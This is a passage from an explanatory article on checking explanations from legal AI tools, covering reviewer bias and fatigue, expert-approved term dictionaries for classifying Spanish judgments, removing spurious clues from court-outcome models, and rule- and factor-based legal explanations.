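The simplest way to keep the court's decision from swaying reviewers is to withhold it, as Xu and colleagues did. The evaluator can also measure the decision's influence by revealing it to a random half of the reviewers. If that half approves more of the planted errors that favour the decision than the other half does, the evaluator should discount approvals from anyone who knew it.

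Reviewers who see the tool's answer first, such as "violation, 87 per cent", can anchor on it, which means they adjust too little from that starting point. Thomson Reuters mentions a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors. If reviewers record their own answer and confidence before seeing the tool's answer, the evaluator can count how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

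The evaluator should ask reviewers for only an outcome and a confidence level, not their reasons, so that they are less likely to reject a sound explanation because it differs from their own.

Some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries and misread cases harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One said the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis produce text that "sounds reasonable" but often cite cases that don't support the stated principle.

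Fluent text can also leave out too much. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it. The students who read the summary could not answer questions about the case correctly or fully because the summary lacked much of the detail.

One remedy is to mix in explanations written by lawyers. These also provide a baseline, since a 30 per cent rejection rate for the tool is weaker evidence against it if reviewers also reject 25 per cent of the lawyers' explanations. The evaluator should plant errors in both kinds. The sound but awkwardly written explanations used to test an LLM judge can also show whether human reviewers are grading the writing.

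Mixing AI and human answers does not remove the influence of style. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* reports on a 2026 study in which 16 contracts professors compared pairs of short, anonymous answers. Over 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a professor's about three-quarters of the time. The professors could not simply favour colleagues, because the answers were anonymous, but their preference doesn't show that the chosen answers contained no errors.

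The evidence on fatigue in legal review is thin, but routine review does miss serious defects. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found four cases with defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. It estimates that one court may issue many hundreds of erroneous default judgments in debt cases every year. Tiredness, time pressure and poor training could each contribute to these errors.

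Tired lawyers can miss errors even in a blinded test. The evaluator should spread planted errors evenly over a session and compare detection rates from hour to hour. A lawyer who catches eight of ten errors in the first hour but only four of ten in the fourth needs shorter sessions. Each lawyer should also get the explanations in a different order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Bad experiences may have made the first group more careful, but careful students are also more likely to find fabrications, and the survey doesn't show which came first.

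Hiding the tool's name removes some of this influence, and asking for the lawyer's own answer first limits the rest. After the test, the evaluator can show reviewers the planted errors they missed, which gives them a bad experience without harming a client. John and colleagues also measured how often AI systems gave wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Measuring this in reviewers would be useful too, because a lawyer who confidently approves a wrong explanation is unlikely to ask a colleague to check it.

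### When explanations make checking cheaper

Explanations can still help if they make checking an answer quicker than working it out again. The LSAT explanations probably saved little effort, because a reader had to work through the question to find the flaw in an argument. When a legal tool cites a specific paragraph, the lawyer can go straight to that paragraph to check the answer.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested AI highlighting and one-sentence AI summaries with 206 law students who answered questions about legal complaints. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. This may be partly because highlights lead readers to the original text, while summaries give them another text to check.

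In a 2023 analysis of law students' reading behaviour, Nielsen and colleagues found that students with and without highlights divided their time among the parts of a complaint in much the same way. Those with highlights apparently did not save time by reading only the highlighted parts.

Speed alone can be misleading, however. Nielsen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Norkute and others, in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Highlights based on attention weights cut their review time from 148 to 83 seconds per document and increased their trust in the summaries. The highlights may have made checking easier, or the employees may have checked less carefully. Including some summaries known to be wrong would show which had happened.

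People may also stop checking unless something looks wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), non-experts assessed factual claims with help from an AI system and could inspect the evidence behind its verdicts. They used the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This saves time if errors are visible in the explanation, but offers little protection against a fluent explanation that misreads a real case.

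In the Pakistani experiment, targeted training shifted judges' use of AI away from open-ended legal questions and towards tasks such as improving a text, where the output takes less effort to verify.

The possible time savings depend on how long each check takes. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to decide a case from scratch and 15 minutes to check an explanation. Checking the 1,000 explanations in the invented example would take 250 hours, and redoing the 125 flagged cases would take another 125 hours. The total would be 375 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to decide every case from scratch, but 20 wrong explanations would still get through.

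If the lawyer has to read most of the file to look for a missing counter-argument, a check might take 50 minutes. The total would then be about 958 hours, and the explanations would have saved almost no time.

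## Building an expert-in-the-loop dictionary

When a lawyer checks explanations one at a time, the work helps only with those cases. A developer can store some of the lawyer's knowledge in an expert-in-the-loop dictionary, a list of terms that a domain expert has approved for a legal category. The expert reviews the list once, and the software uses it in every later explanation for that category.

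*Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments* (González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the phrase "expert-in-the-loop dictionary" while describing a system that sorts Spanish judgments by area of law and explains each classification in a sentence. The researchers also published one complete questionnaire and six finished explanations, so readers can see what the expert approved.

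### Sorting judgments with decision trees

E4Legal Analytics, a company that took part in the project, supplied 96,163 judgments. Each belongs to a jurisdiction, which here means a branch of law, such as criminal or administrative law, rather than a territory. For filing purposes, a legal expert had given each judgment a main category within its jurisdiction, such as Family Law, and up to two alternatives. The system predicts this main category rather than who won, so a lawyer can check its output far more easily than a prediction of "violation" in the detention case.

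The software removes accents and very common words, and reduces the remaining words to their base form. It then counts single words, pairs of words, and strings of three to seven characters, which may include spaces. A string such as "hipotec" is useful because it occurs in several Spanish words about mortgages. The software drops any words, pairs or strings that occur in fewer than 5 per cent or more than 50 per cent of the documents. From the rest, it keeps the fifth that a statistical test links most strongly to the categories. This still leaves each classifier with about 28,000 to 36,000 features.

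A decision tree is a branching series of tests. One test might be whether "hipotec" occurs more than twice, and each result leads to another test or to a category. A random forest combines the votes of many trees trained on different samples of the data. The researchers trained a forest of 200 to 2,000 trees for each of six jurisdictions.

The forests picked the main category for 78 to 97 per cent of test judgments, depending on the jurisdiction. The researchers also report accuracy "well above 90%", but that figure counts an alternative category as correct. Even by that measure, the forest for criminal law scored just below 90 per cent.

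### From fragments to words

The software turns the trained trees into lists of terms in four steps:

1. It follows the paths that end at a given category.
2. It keeps each feature that passed a "more than" test on the path, which means that the judgment contained the feature more often than the threshold.
3. It rebuilds character strings into words.
4. It collects the results in one list per category, with the most frequent first.

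In the third step, the software discards strings of fewer than four characters. It replaces each remaining string with the longest word or word pair that contains it among the features the software kept. If no word or word pair contains the string, it uses the longest character string that does. "Hipotec" and "ecario" both become "hipotecario" (mortgage-related), and the software adds their counts to the count for that word.

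This method can give wrong results because it matches a string against a list of features, not against the judgment. For example, "segur" occurs in both "seguridad" (security) and "seguro" (insurance). If the longest match in the list is "seguridad social", an insurance dispute could receive an explanation that mentions social security.

Some strings remain fragments even in finished explanations. One explanation of a mortgage case includes "EY 1/20", which the researchers think may come from "Ley 1/20", the start of a law's number. That could be either Law 1/2000, Spain's Civil Procedure Act, or Law 1/2013, which protects mortgage debtors, so a reader can't tell which law the judgment cited.

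The group's earlier system, described in *Explainable Machine Learning multi-label classification of Spanish legal judgements* (De Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem by using only whole words and word pairs, which it ranked with LIME. The group also replaced the names of judges, lawyers and parties with tags before training, to avoid bias in the model. González-González and colleagues don't describe such a step, although their system reads the header of each judgment, which names the participants. A reviewer of their term lists should therefore watch for pieces of names.

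### Two questions about 1,600 terms

A lawyer from E4Legal Analytics reviewed the 50 most frequent terms for each category. She answered two questions about each term:

- "Is this term relevant in legal texts?"
- "Is this term relevant to the law category A pertaining to the jurisdiction B?"

She reviewed up to 1,600 terms across 32 categories and gave up to 3,200 answers. At ten seconds an answer, that would take about nine hours. The researchers published only percentages, but all are even numbers, which fits a full list of 50 terms in every category. If so, 1,495 terms passed the first question and 1,500 passed the second, about 94 per cent each time. The table shows six of the 32 categories.

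| Jurisdiction and category | Judgments | Passed question 1 | Passed question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: Family Law | 11,489 | 100% | 100% |
| Administrative: Patrimonial Liability of the Administration | 1,847 | 94% | 100% |
| Administrative: Social Security Law | 245 | 90% | 92% |
| Social: Labour Administration Law | 114 | 94% | 78% |
| Criminal: Offences against Territory Planning | 226 | 76% | 76% |
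| Criminal: Penitentiary Rights | 75 | 74% | 74% |

The complete questionnaire covers Social Security Law in the administrative jurisdiction. The lawyer answered "no" to both questions for four of the 50 terms: "refundido" (consolidated), "españa" (Spain), "l segur" and "eral se". For "español" (Spanish), she answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The researchers mention only the other four terms as discarded, which suggests that the second answer decided whether a term entered the dictionary.

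Three of those four terms probably come from the title of Spain's main social security statute, the *Texto Refundido de la Ley General de la Seguridad Social*. After the software removes common words, the title contains "refundido" and "general seguridad", and the latter contains both "l segur" and "eral se". If so, the classifier was using an excellent clue, and the lawyer rejected it because she saw only pieces of it. González-González and colleagues note that "l segur" is probably relevant. Broken text caused the same difficulty in the expert review of human rights highlights.

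### The sentence a user reads

The software inserts the terms found in the dictionary into a fixed sentence, which names the judgment, the jurisdiction and the category and states that these relevant terms can explain the classification. A second sentence lists terms that are not in the dictionary as "other terms taken into account".

In a labour law case, the approved terms were "ordinario" (ordinary), "reclamacion" (claim), "medida" (measure) and "estatuto" (statute), which would suit almost any lawsuit. The other terms, such as "estatuto trabajadores" (Workers' Statute), "centro trabajo" (workplace) and "empresa demandado" (defendant company), were much more informative. The researchers acknowledge that some useful terms appeared too rarely to be in the lawyer's top 50.

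The explanation of a family law case works better. Its approved terms include "progenitor" (parent), "hijo" (child) and "pension alimenticio" (maintenance payment). But "mensual" (monthly) appears in both its lists, so the software apparently treated two versions of the same word as different terms.

The order of the terms may also mislead readers, because approved terms come first even if an unapproved term had more influence on the result. The second list contains everything outside the dictionary, so it mixes terms the lawyer rejected with terms she never saw.

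The software should keep rejected terms visible, since one of them, like the prison's name in the detention case, may be the only sign of a defect. It should show three groups: approved terms, terms the model used although a reviewer rejected them, and terms nobody has reviewed.

### What the lawyer's approval validates

González-González and colleagues write in their abstract that "legal experts" validated the system, but they describe a review by one lawyer, who worked for the company that supplied the data. They also write that non-experts can easily understand the explanations, though they report no user test to support this.

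More importantly, the lawyer assessed isolated terms, not the explanations of particular judgments. A judgment about a civil servant's pay, for example, would probably contain "funcionario" (civil servant), "carrera" (career), "puesto trabajo" (post) and "retribución" (pay). The lawyer approved all four terms for Social Security Law, so if the classifier wrongly filed the judgment under that category, its explanation could consist entirely of approved terms. The forest for administrative law missed the main category in 13 to 14 per cent of test judgments.

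A term can be relevant to a category without distinguishing it from others. The lawyer approved "funcion publica" (civil service) and "responsabilidad patrimonial" (patrimonial liability) for Social Security Law, although each appears in the name of another category in the same jurisdiction. A dispute over a civil servant's sick pay may well involve both civil service and social security law, so her answers are defensible. But "funcion publica" doesn't explain why the classifier chose Social Security Law over Civil Service Law.

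Her answers to the two questions are also inconsistent. In nine of the 32 categories, more terms passed the second question (relevance to the category) than the first (relevance in legal texts), although a term relevant to a category of legal texts should also be relevant in legal texts. At least 17 terms must have passed the second question but not the first.

She may have taken the first question to mean "Is this a legal term?" That would explain why "español" failed it, but not why "trabajo" (work) and "enfermedad" (illness) passed. *Enhancing Automatic Term Extraction with Large Language Models via Syntactic Retrieval* (2025) describes a dataset that separates specific terms, which mainly experts understand, from common terms that the public knows and terms from other fields. These categories could make the question clearer. "Hijo" is a common term but still central to the family law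 category.

The approval rates don't show much about the model either, because a term can be on a decision path without affecting the result. Suppose a tree first tests whether "contrato" (contract) occurs more than three times. Whether or not it does, the tree then tests whether "progenitor" occurs more than twice, and if so, the path ends at Family Law. If a judgment used both words many times, the software would list both, although "contrato" made no difference.

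*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that trees almost always have paths with unnecessary tests, and proves that even the smallest possible tree can have them. It also provides fast algorithms for removing these tests from explanations of single trees. For a forest, a tester can use a deletion test instead.

### Terms that never reached the lawyer

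The software keeps only features that passed a "more than" test, so it can't report that a missing word affected the result. In one jurisdiction, the forest sorts judgments into two categories, Contract Law and Rights in Rem (property rights). It may put a judgment under Contract Law mainly because the text hardly mentions mortgages, but the explanation will list only words that appear in the text. Developers could fix this easily, because the trees also record the tests that a judgment failed. The software could add a sentence such as "The judgment rarely or never mentions these terms", with its own dictionary.

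Before training, the software drops any word that appears in fewer than 5 per cent of documents. Only 75 of the more than 15,000 criminal judgments are on prison law. The software would drop even a word that appears in all 75 and nowhere else, because it would occur in less than 1 per cent of the documents.

The cut-off may partly explain the low approval rates in small categories. Seven categories had rates below 90 per cent on the second question, and each made up less than 5 per cent of the judgments in its jurisdiction. Because of the cut-off, the trees had to identify these categories by words that also occur elsewhere, which a lawyer is more likely to find irrelevant. But at least five other categories were just as small and had rates of 92 to 100 per cent, so the cut-off can't be the whole explanation.

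The limit of 50 terms then removes more terms. In other fields, useful terms are often rare. *Extracting domain-specific terms using contextual word embeddings* (2025) uses a collection of 12 texts in which people marked 9,657 different technical terms, and many of them occur only once or twice in their field. A longer list would help, but a lawyer's time is limited, so how the software picks the terms also matters.

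Picking the most frequent terms favours words that are common everywhere. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (2012) instead ranks words by both frequency and exclusivity, which is how specific a word is to one topic. This ranking would probably move "trabajo" down the list for Social Security Law and move "cotiza", from the word for paying contributions, up.

### A second reviewer and decoy terms

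Experts often disagree about which terms belong to a field. For *CoastTerm* (2024), annotators marked terms in scientific abstracts about coasts, and their mean Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, below the 0.66 the researchers required. *Enhancing Automatic Term Extraction* also covers a dataset that has two versions because two experts still disagreed after several rounds. Two lawyers answering yes or no about a list would probably agree more often, since that is easier than marking terms in running text. Even so, a second lawyer, preferably from outside the company, would need to review the Spanish dictionaries to show how much they depend on one person's views. The developer can then report the two lawyers' agreement with a measure such as kappa.

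The developer should also mix in decoys, terms that do not belong on the list. The idea comes from research on topic models, programs that group words into themes. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes two ways to test such groups. People can rate each group directly or try to spot an "intruder", a word that is unlikely in that group but typical of another. *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019) took the intruder from the most probable words of another topic.

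For a legal dictionary, the decoys should come from the top terms of another category in the same jurisdiction, without any that are also on the list under review. The two lawyers in this invented example each review 50 real terms and 15 decoys:

| | Real terms approved | Decoys approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 47 of 50 | 3 of 15 |
| Lawyer B | 47 of 50 | 12 of 15 |

Lawyers A and B both approved 94 per cent of the real terms, the same as the average in the Spanish study. Lawyer A's approval is informative because she rejected most of the decoys. Lawyer B approved 80 per cent of the decoys, so he would probably have approved most legal words from that jurisdiction.

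A decoy can be relevant to two categories, so Lawyer B isn't necessarily careless. The question may be too easy to answer with "yes". A stricter version would be "Would this term help you decide that a judgment belongs to Social Security Law and not to another administrative category?" Lawyers should also answer a separate question about whether they can tell what the term refers to, so that fragments such as "eral se" go back to the developer for repair instead of being counted as irrelevant.

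### Reviewing terms in context

A lawyer who sees only "baja" can't tell whether it means sick leave or "low". The software should show each term in several passages from judgments where it was on the decision path, with the original fragment highlighted. The lawyer will then notice if "segur" came from "seguro" but the list has "seguridad social". At a minute per term, 1,600 terms would take about 27 hours, compared with perhaps nine for the original review. If that takes too long, the developer could show passages only for fragments, ambiguous words and terms on which the two lawyers disagree.

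In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), 16 people who worked in or studied law labelled phrases in the context of legal cases as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, and the majority decided each label. A "forbidden" label would also be useful in a dictionary. For example, a judge's name may be a good clue to a judgment's category, because judges specialise, but a classifier that relies on it will fail when the judge moves to another court.

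Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues (2021) built CASE, a tool for writing search rules, which they describe in *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification*. One such rule, "cannot OR apparent OR definition OR prohibit", finds the analysis section of a court opinion. The user sees at once how well a rule works and can open the texts it misclassified. While writing rules for trade secret cases, the researchers found a mislabeled case.

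Their results also show that well-chosen terms can miss a lot. They wrote rules to recognise different kinds of sentences in decisions on American veterans' claims. For legal citations, 96 per cent of the sentences the rules selected were correct, and the rules found 99 per cent of all citations. For findings of fact, 71 per cent of the selected sentences were correct, but the rules found only 38 per cent of the findings. Citations follow a fixed format, while judges can state a finding in many ways. A dictionary will probably have the same weakness in categories without standard vocabulary.

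### Measuring coverage

Approval rates describe the terms that the lawyer saw. Coverage describes how much of the finished explanations the dictionary accounts for:

Term coverage = approved terms shown / all terms shown

These are the figures for the six explanations that González-González and colleagues published:

| Category of the judgment | Approved terms | Other terms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
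| Labour Law | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Administrative Law | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Contract Law (Commerce) | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Crimes against property and the economy | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Rights in Rem (Common/Commerce) | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Family Law | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| All six | 59 | 60 | 50% |

The lawyer approved about 94 per cent of the terms she reviewed, but only half of the terms in these six explanations are in the dictionaries. Six examples are too few for a general estimate. Each one lists exactly ten terms that are not in the dictionaries, which suggests that the software cuts that list off at ten. If so, the dictionaries cover less than half of the terms.

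Counting variants of the same term separately can also raise the score. The 15 approved terms for the Rights in Rem judgment include "hipotecaria", "hipotecario" and "garantia hipotecario". They also include "prestamo" (loan) twice, with and without a comma. The software should merge such variants before anyone calculates coverage.

In practice, a developer should use a larger random sample. Suppose the explanations of 200 labour judgments show 2,800 terms in total, of which 1,100 are approved. Coverage is 39 per cent, and 30 of the judgments have fewer than three approved terms. The developer ranks the unapproved terms by the number of judgments they appear in and sends the top 20 to the lawyers, who approve 14, including "estatuto trabajadores" and "centro trabajo". The 14 account for 620 of the terms shown, so coverage rises to 1,720 / 2,800, or 61 per cent.

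The developer should then measure coverage again on new judgments, because the added terms were those that best fit the first sample. Reviewers could also reach 100 per cent coverage by approving everything, so the developer should report the approval rate for decoys alongside the coverage figure.

Measuring coverage of the terms shown can't reveal which terms the software omits. To find these gaps, a lawyer can read ten judgments without the term list and write down the words that point to the category. If she notes 40 terms and the dictionary contains 22 of them, it covers 55 per cent of her terms. If the model uses 11 of the 18 missing terms but they ranked below the top 50, the developer can add them. The other seven aren't features of the model, so listing them would make the explanation unfaithful.

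The seven terms could go into a dictionary that serves as the classifier. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) uses such a dictionary to detect corruption in Brazilian audit reports. Its author compiled it with a research assistant after reading hundreds of reports, and included synonyms and several phrases for the same irregularity. Both "bem nao localizad" (goods not located) and "desaparecimento materiais" (disappearance of materials) indicate missing goods. Experts can add any term to such a dictionary, because a match is the actual reason for the result.

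### Records and updates

Each entry needs its own record, since a bare list of approved words doesn't show where or when the approval applies. The record should contain:

- the jurisdiction and category
- the term, the original fragments and an example passage
- each reviewer's name, verdict and reason, with the date
- the version of the model that used the term

The jurisdiction matters because several Spanish jurisdictions have a category for contract law. "Consumidor" (consumer) may be typical of contract disputes in one jurisdiction and rare in another, so an expert's approval of the term in one shouldn't automatically apply to the other.

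The date matters because the law changes. Two of the Spanish categories cover *faltas*, minor offences that Spain removed from its Criminal Code in 2015. Those dictionaries are still useful for sorting older judgments, but an explanation of a recent case should not present their terms as current law. A lawyer can also search the records for every entry that depends on a repealed statute.

The dictionary also depends on the model, because retraining the forest changes its paths and brings other terms into the top 50. Suppose that 38 of the 50 terms in each category stay the same. The reviewers then check 12 new terms per category, or 384 across all 32 categories, instead of 1,600. They should also recheck a few of the old terms, because a familiar word may now stand for different fragments.

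The developer should keep rejected terms on record too. Otherwise, "españa" will come back as a new term after each retraining, and another lawyer may approve it without knowing that a colleague rejected it.

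## Using expert vocabulary to correct a model and check its text

A record of rejected terms can also show developers what is wrong with the model, but only if nobody uses the dictionary to hide the evidence.

Suppose the tool in the detention case relies mainly on the prison's name. A lawyer rejects the name because it has no bearing on Article 5(3), and the software stops showing it. The explanation now lists "detention", "extended" and "remand", which all sound relevant. It is more plausible but less faithful, because the tool still relies on the prison's name and will make the same prediction for the next applicant from that prison.

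Besides keeping rejected terms visible, the developer should log each one as a possible fault in the model and test its effect by deleting or replacing it. The right response depends on why the lawyer rejected the term:

| Reason for the rejection | Result of the test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The software broke a good term into pieces | The full phrase affects the prediction | Repair the term and ask the lawyer again |
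| The word has no legal significance | The prediction hardly changes | Keep the entry in the log |
| The word has no legal significance | The prediction changes | Correct the model |

### Finding words that predict the outcome but should not

Developers can look for bad terms before they turn up in explanations. In 2022, T.Y.S.S and colleagues searched European Court cases for such terms before training their final models.

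They trained decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row about the words in a text. They noted which words the trees used, deleted those words from the texts and trained new trees, then repeated the process. Small trees pick only the strongest clues, so each deletion brings out the next strongest. To exclude rare words, the researchers also scored each word by its local mutual information with an outcome:

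LMI(word, outcome) = p(word, outcome) × log [p(word | outcome) / p(word)]

The logarithm is large if the word is much more common with that outcome than in general. The first factor measures how often the word and the outcome occur together, so a surname that appears in only one file scores low.

A co-author who specialises in the Court then sorted the words into legally genuine and spurious ones. She listed eight spurious words for the task of predicting whether the Court found any violation: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Several of these probably come from the standard opening sentence of inadmissible cases. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, neural models changed their prediction, so they were wrongly relying on at least this word.

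Her lists for the other prediction tasks are less convincing. She accepted a word only if it could form part of legal reasoning on its own, and used the daily vocabulary of a human rights lawyer at the Court as her guide. She rejected "religious" because the important word in "religious freedom" is "freedom". She also rejected "detained", "hearing" and "investigation" for predicting which articles an applicant relied on, although detention is a good reason to consider Article 5. Judging words in isolation caused similar problems in the Spanish dictionaries. The researchers acknowledge that other experts might have divided the words differently.

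### Training the model not to use them

The researchers' model has an encoder, which turns the case file into a set of numbers, and a classifier, which predicts the outcome from those numbers. They added more classifiers, called discriminators, which use the same numbers to predict which spurious words the file contains, which state the case is against, and how long the facts are. The state and length should not affect the outcome, but both differed between cases with and without violations.

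During training, each discriminator learns to guess as accurately as it can. The encoder learns to help the classifier and hinder the discriminators, which means that it minimises:

outcome error − λ × discriminators' error

λ sets the size of the encoder's penalty when its output reveals a spurious clue. A gradient reversal layer lets all the parts train at once. It passes the encoder's output to a discriminator unchanged, but reverses the direction of the corrections that come back and scales them by λ.

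For example, suppose a small change to the encoder would make "represented" easier to detect and would reduce the outcome error by 0.10 and the discriminator's error by 0.30. If λ is 0.2, the total changes by −0.10 + 0.06 = −0.04, so training makes the change. If λ is 0.5, the total changes by −0.10 + 0.15 = +0.05, so training moves the encoder in the opposite direction.

Adversarial training therefore discourages the model from using a word but may not prevent it. The encoder may also learn to keep the information in a form that its own discriminator doesn't detect. To check, a developer can train a new discriminator on the finished encoder's output and insert the word into a few files to see whether the predictions still change.

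The model may also use a substitute, such as the town's name instead of the prison's. Similarly, when T.Y.S.S and colleagues predicted which articles applicants had relied on, deleting the most predictive words hardly reduced the trees' accuracy, because the trees used other words on the same topics instead.

### Small gains and little loss of accuracy

The table compares an ordinary model with one trained against all three kinds of distraction. The researchers had also removed the paragraph numbers from the second model's text. Alignment is the Precision@Oracle score, which measures how well the model's top paragraphs match those an expert marked.

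| Prediction task | Alignment: random | Alignment: ordinary | Alignment: corrected | F1: ordinary | F1: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Court find any violation? | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Which articles did the applicant rely on? | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which articles did it violate, given those the applicant relied on? | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

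Alignment rose by 0.04 to 0.06, so if an expert marked ten paragraphs in a case, the corrected model would find about half a paragraph more on average. Some of this improvement came from removing the paragraph numbers. Adversarial training added 0.03 to 0.04, and the lawyer's word lists added 0.02 to 0.03 on their own.

Chance could explain part of these gains. Because the researchers made five comparisons, including one on development cases, the significance threshold should be about 0.01. Only the result for predicting violated articles meets it, with a p-value of 0.008.

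Accuracy hardly changed, and a slight fall would not necessarily have been a bad sign, because a model can score higher by using misleading clues if the test set contains the same ones as the training set. Testing on files without those clues is fairer, and the ordinary model did far worse once the paragraph numbers were removed.

The lawyer also rated highlights from 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2. Her average rating for whether the model focused on enough text was 0.55, up from 0.15 for a model corrected only by removing paragraph numbers. Her rating for avoiding irrelevant words rose from 0.48 to 0.63. But she had chosen the words the model learned to avoid, so she was likely to prefer the corrected model's highlights. She had also marked the reference passages for the first task in the table. A different expert marked those for the other three tasks, where alignment improved by similar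 amounts.

### Cleaning the data or adding a correction

Developers have to repeat adversarial training for each new model, whereas removing the misleading clue from the training data protects every later model trained on that data.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, tested this on images of handwritten digits. They added a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every training image of a 6, which gave the model an easy shortcut. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a weighted sum of dictionary elements, such as pen strokes, plus a remainder that the dictionary can't express:

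image = weight₁ × element₁ + weight₂ × element₂ + … + remainder

The method then calculates how much each part contributed to the prediction. The researchers removed the elements that overlapped most with the added mark and retrained the model. On test images where the mark appeared equally often on every digit, the retrained model's accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean images.

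The dictionary's elements are parts of the input, so a developer can use the same dictionary to compare different models. The remainder also shows how much of a prediction the dictionary fails to explain, which would be useful in law. However, the researchers supplied the locations of the marks, and they tested the method on images and scientific signals such as heart recordings. It may not work on case files, because a legal sentence is not a sum of its words in the way that an image or signal can be a sum of simpler parts.

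A court that buys a commercial tool usually can't retrain it, but may be able to combine its output with a correction. In Nikitin and Kaski's *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (2021), people who saw a wrong prediction wrote a simple rule that would have given the right answer. The system then combined the two:

final score = α × model's score + (1 − α) × score from the rules

Ten participants wrote 281 rules for classifying product reviews as positive or negative. In most product categories, adding the rules improved accuracy more than giving the model the correct labels.

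This kind of correction leaves the fault in the model. Suppose the detention tool gives "violation" a score of 0.90 because of the prison's name, while a lawyer's rule about careful, individual reasons gives it 0.10. If α, the weight on the tool's score, is 0.85, the final score is 0.78 and the prediction is still "violation." The explanation must show that the score came from both sources.

### Legal factors with definitions

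Many disputes over single words disappear if the dictionary contains legal factors instead of single words. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that strengthens or weakens one side's case. Each entry lists the factor's name, its definition and the side it favours, so an expert can judge more than whether a word sounds relevant.

The best-known list of legal factors has 26 entries and covers American trade secret law. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) reproduces it. One factor applies if a competitor could have discovered the information by taking the product apart, and another applies if the defendant actually did so. Both involve "reverse engineering", so a list of words would not distinguish them.

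In the detention case, one factor might be "repeated reasons", which favours the applicant. It would apply if successive orders extend the detention in nearly the same words without addressing the applicant's situation. Another factor, "individual reasons adopted", would favour the state and apply if an order adopts a submission about that particular applicant. With both factors in the dictionary, a reader can see that an explanation that mentions only the repetition is incomplete.

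Writing such a list usually requires experts to read hundreds of cases. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had language models write the first draft. They used 174 court opinions on whether police had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when they detained a motorist. The models read the analysis and conclusion sections of 50 opinions, ten at a time, and proposed rough factors. A person who didn't know the experts' existing list then merged duplicates and rewrote the definitions. One of the resulting factors was nervous behaviour and evasive answers, which covers sweating, shaking and changes in the driver's story.

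To test the definitions, the researchers had language models mark which factors each opinion contained, then predicted the court's conclusion from those marks alone. The table shows the results for one of their two prediction methods. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Who wrote the final definitions | Factors marked by Llama 3 | Factors marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in the existing list | 0.52 | 0.32 |
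| A person, from the models' drafts | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| A language model, from the models' drafts | 0.24 | 0.36 |

With Llama's marks, human editing made a large difference, but with GPT-4o's marks it didn't help. The definitions edited by a language model came last under the other prediction method with both models' marks. These scores are imprecise because the researchers kept only about 35 cases, a fifth of the total, for testing.

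A good score also doesn't prove that a definition is legally correct. "Represented" would have scored well too, since it predicted outcomes in the human rights cases. So a lawyer still has to approve each definition, but can start from a draft. The models also generated a factor, or part of one, that may have been missing from the experts' list.

A language model's internal numbers may contain information about a factor even if the model doesn't understand it as a lawyer would. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to detect all 26 trade secret factors from the internal numbers of three small models. The classifiers were almost perfect on short, computer-generated passages, but so was a program that only counted words and word pairs. The result can't show whether the models had learned the legal concepts or just the usual wording, and it doesn't show that a model uses the information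 to reach a conclusion.

### Rules written by experts

Factors describe facts, while rules say what follows from them. Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup (2024), in *FÆRDXEL*, turned the whole of Danish traffic law into rules that a computer can apply. In plain language, the rule for section 4.1 says that a person has broken the law at a given time if:

- the person is a road user
- a sign, road marking, traffic light or similar object gives an instruction
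- the person and the object are on the same road
- the person is not following the instruction

The third condition came from a legal commentary, because the statute leaves it implicit. Every part of a rule has a plain-language version. A user can click on a conclusion to see the rule behind it, then on each condition to see why the system treats it as met, down to the facts of the case. In a real case about illegal overtaking, a sign and road markings both prohibited overtaking, so the system produced a separate argument from each.

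As with the Dutch tax software, the explanation consists of the rules that produced the answer. A lawyer who finds an error can point to the faulty condition, and correcting it changes both the answer and the explanation.

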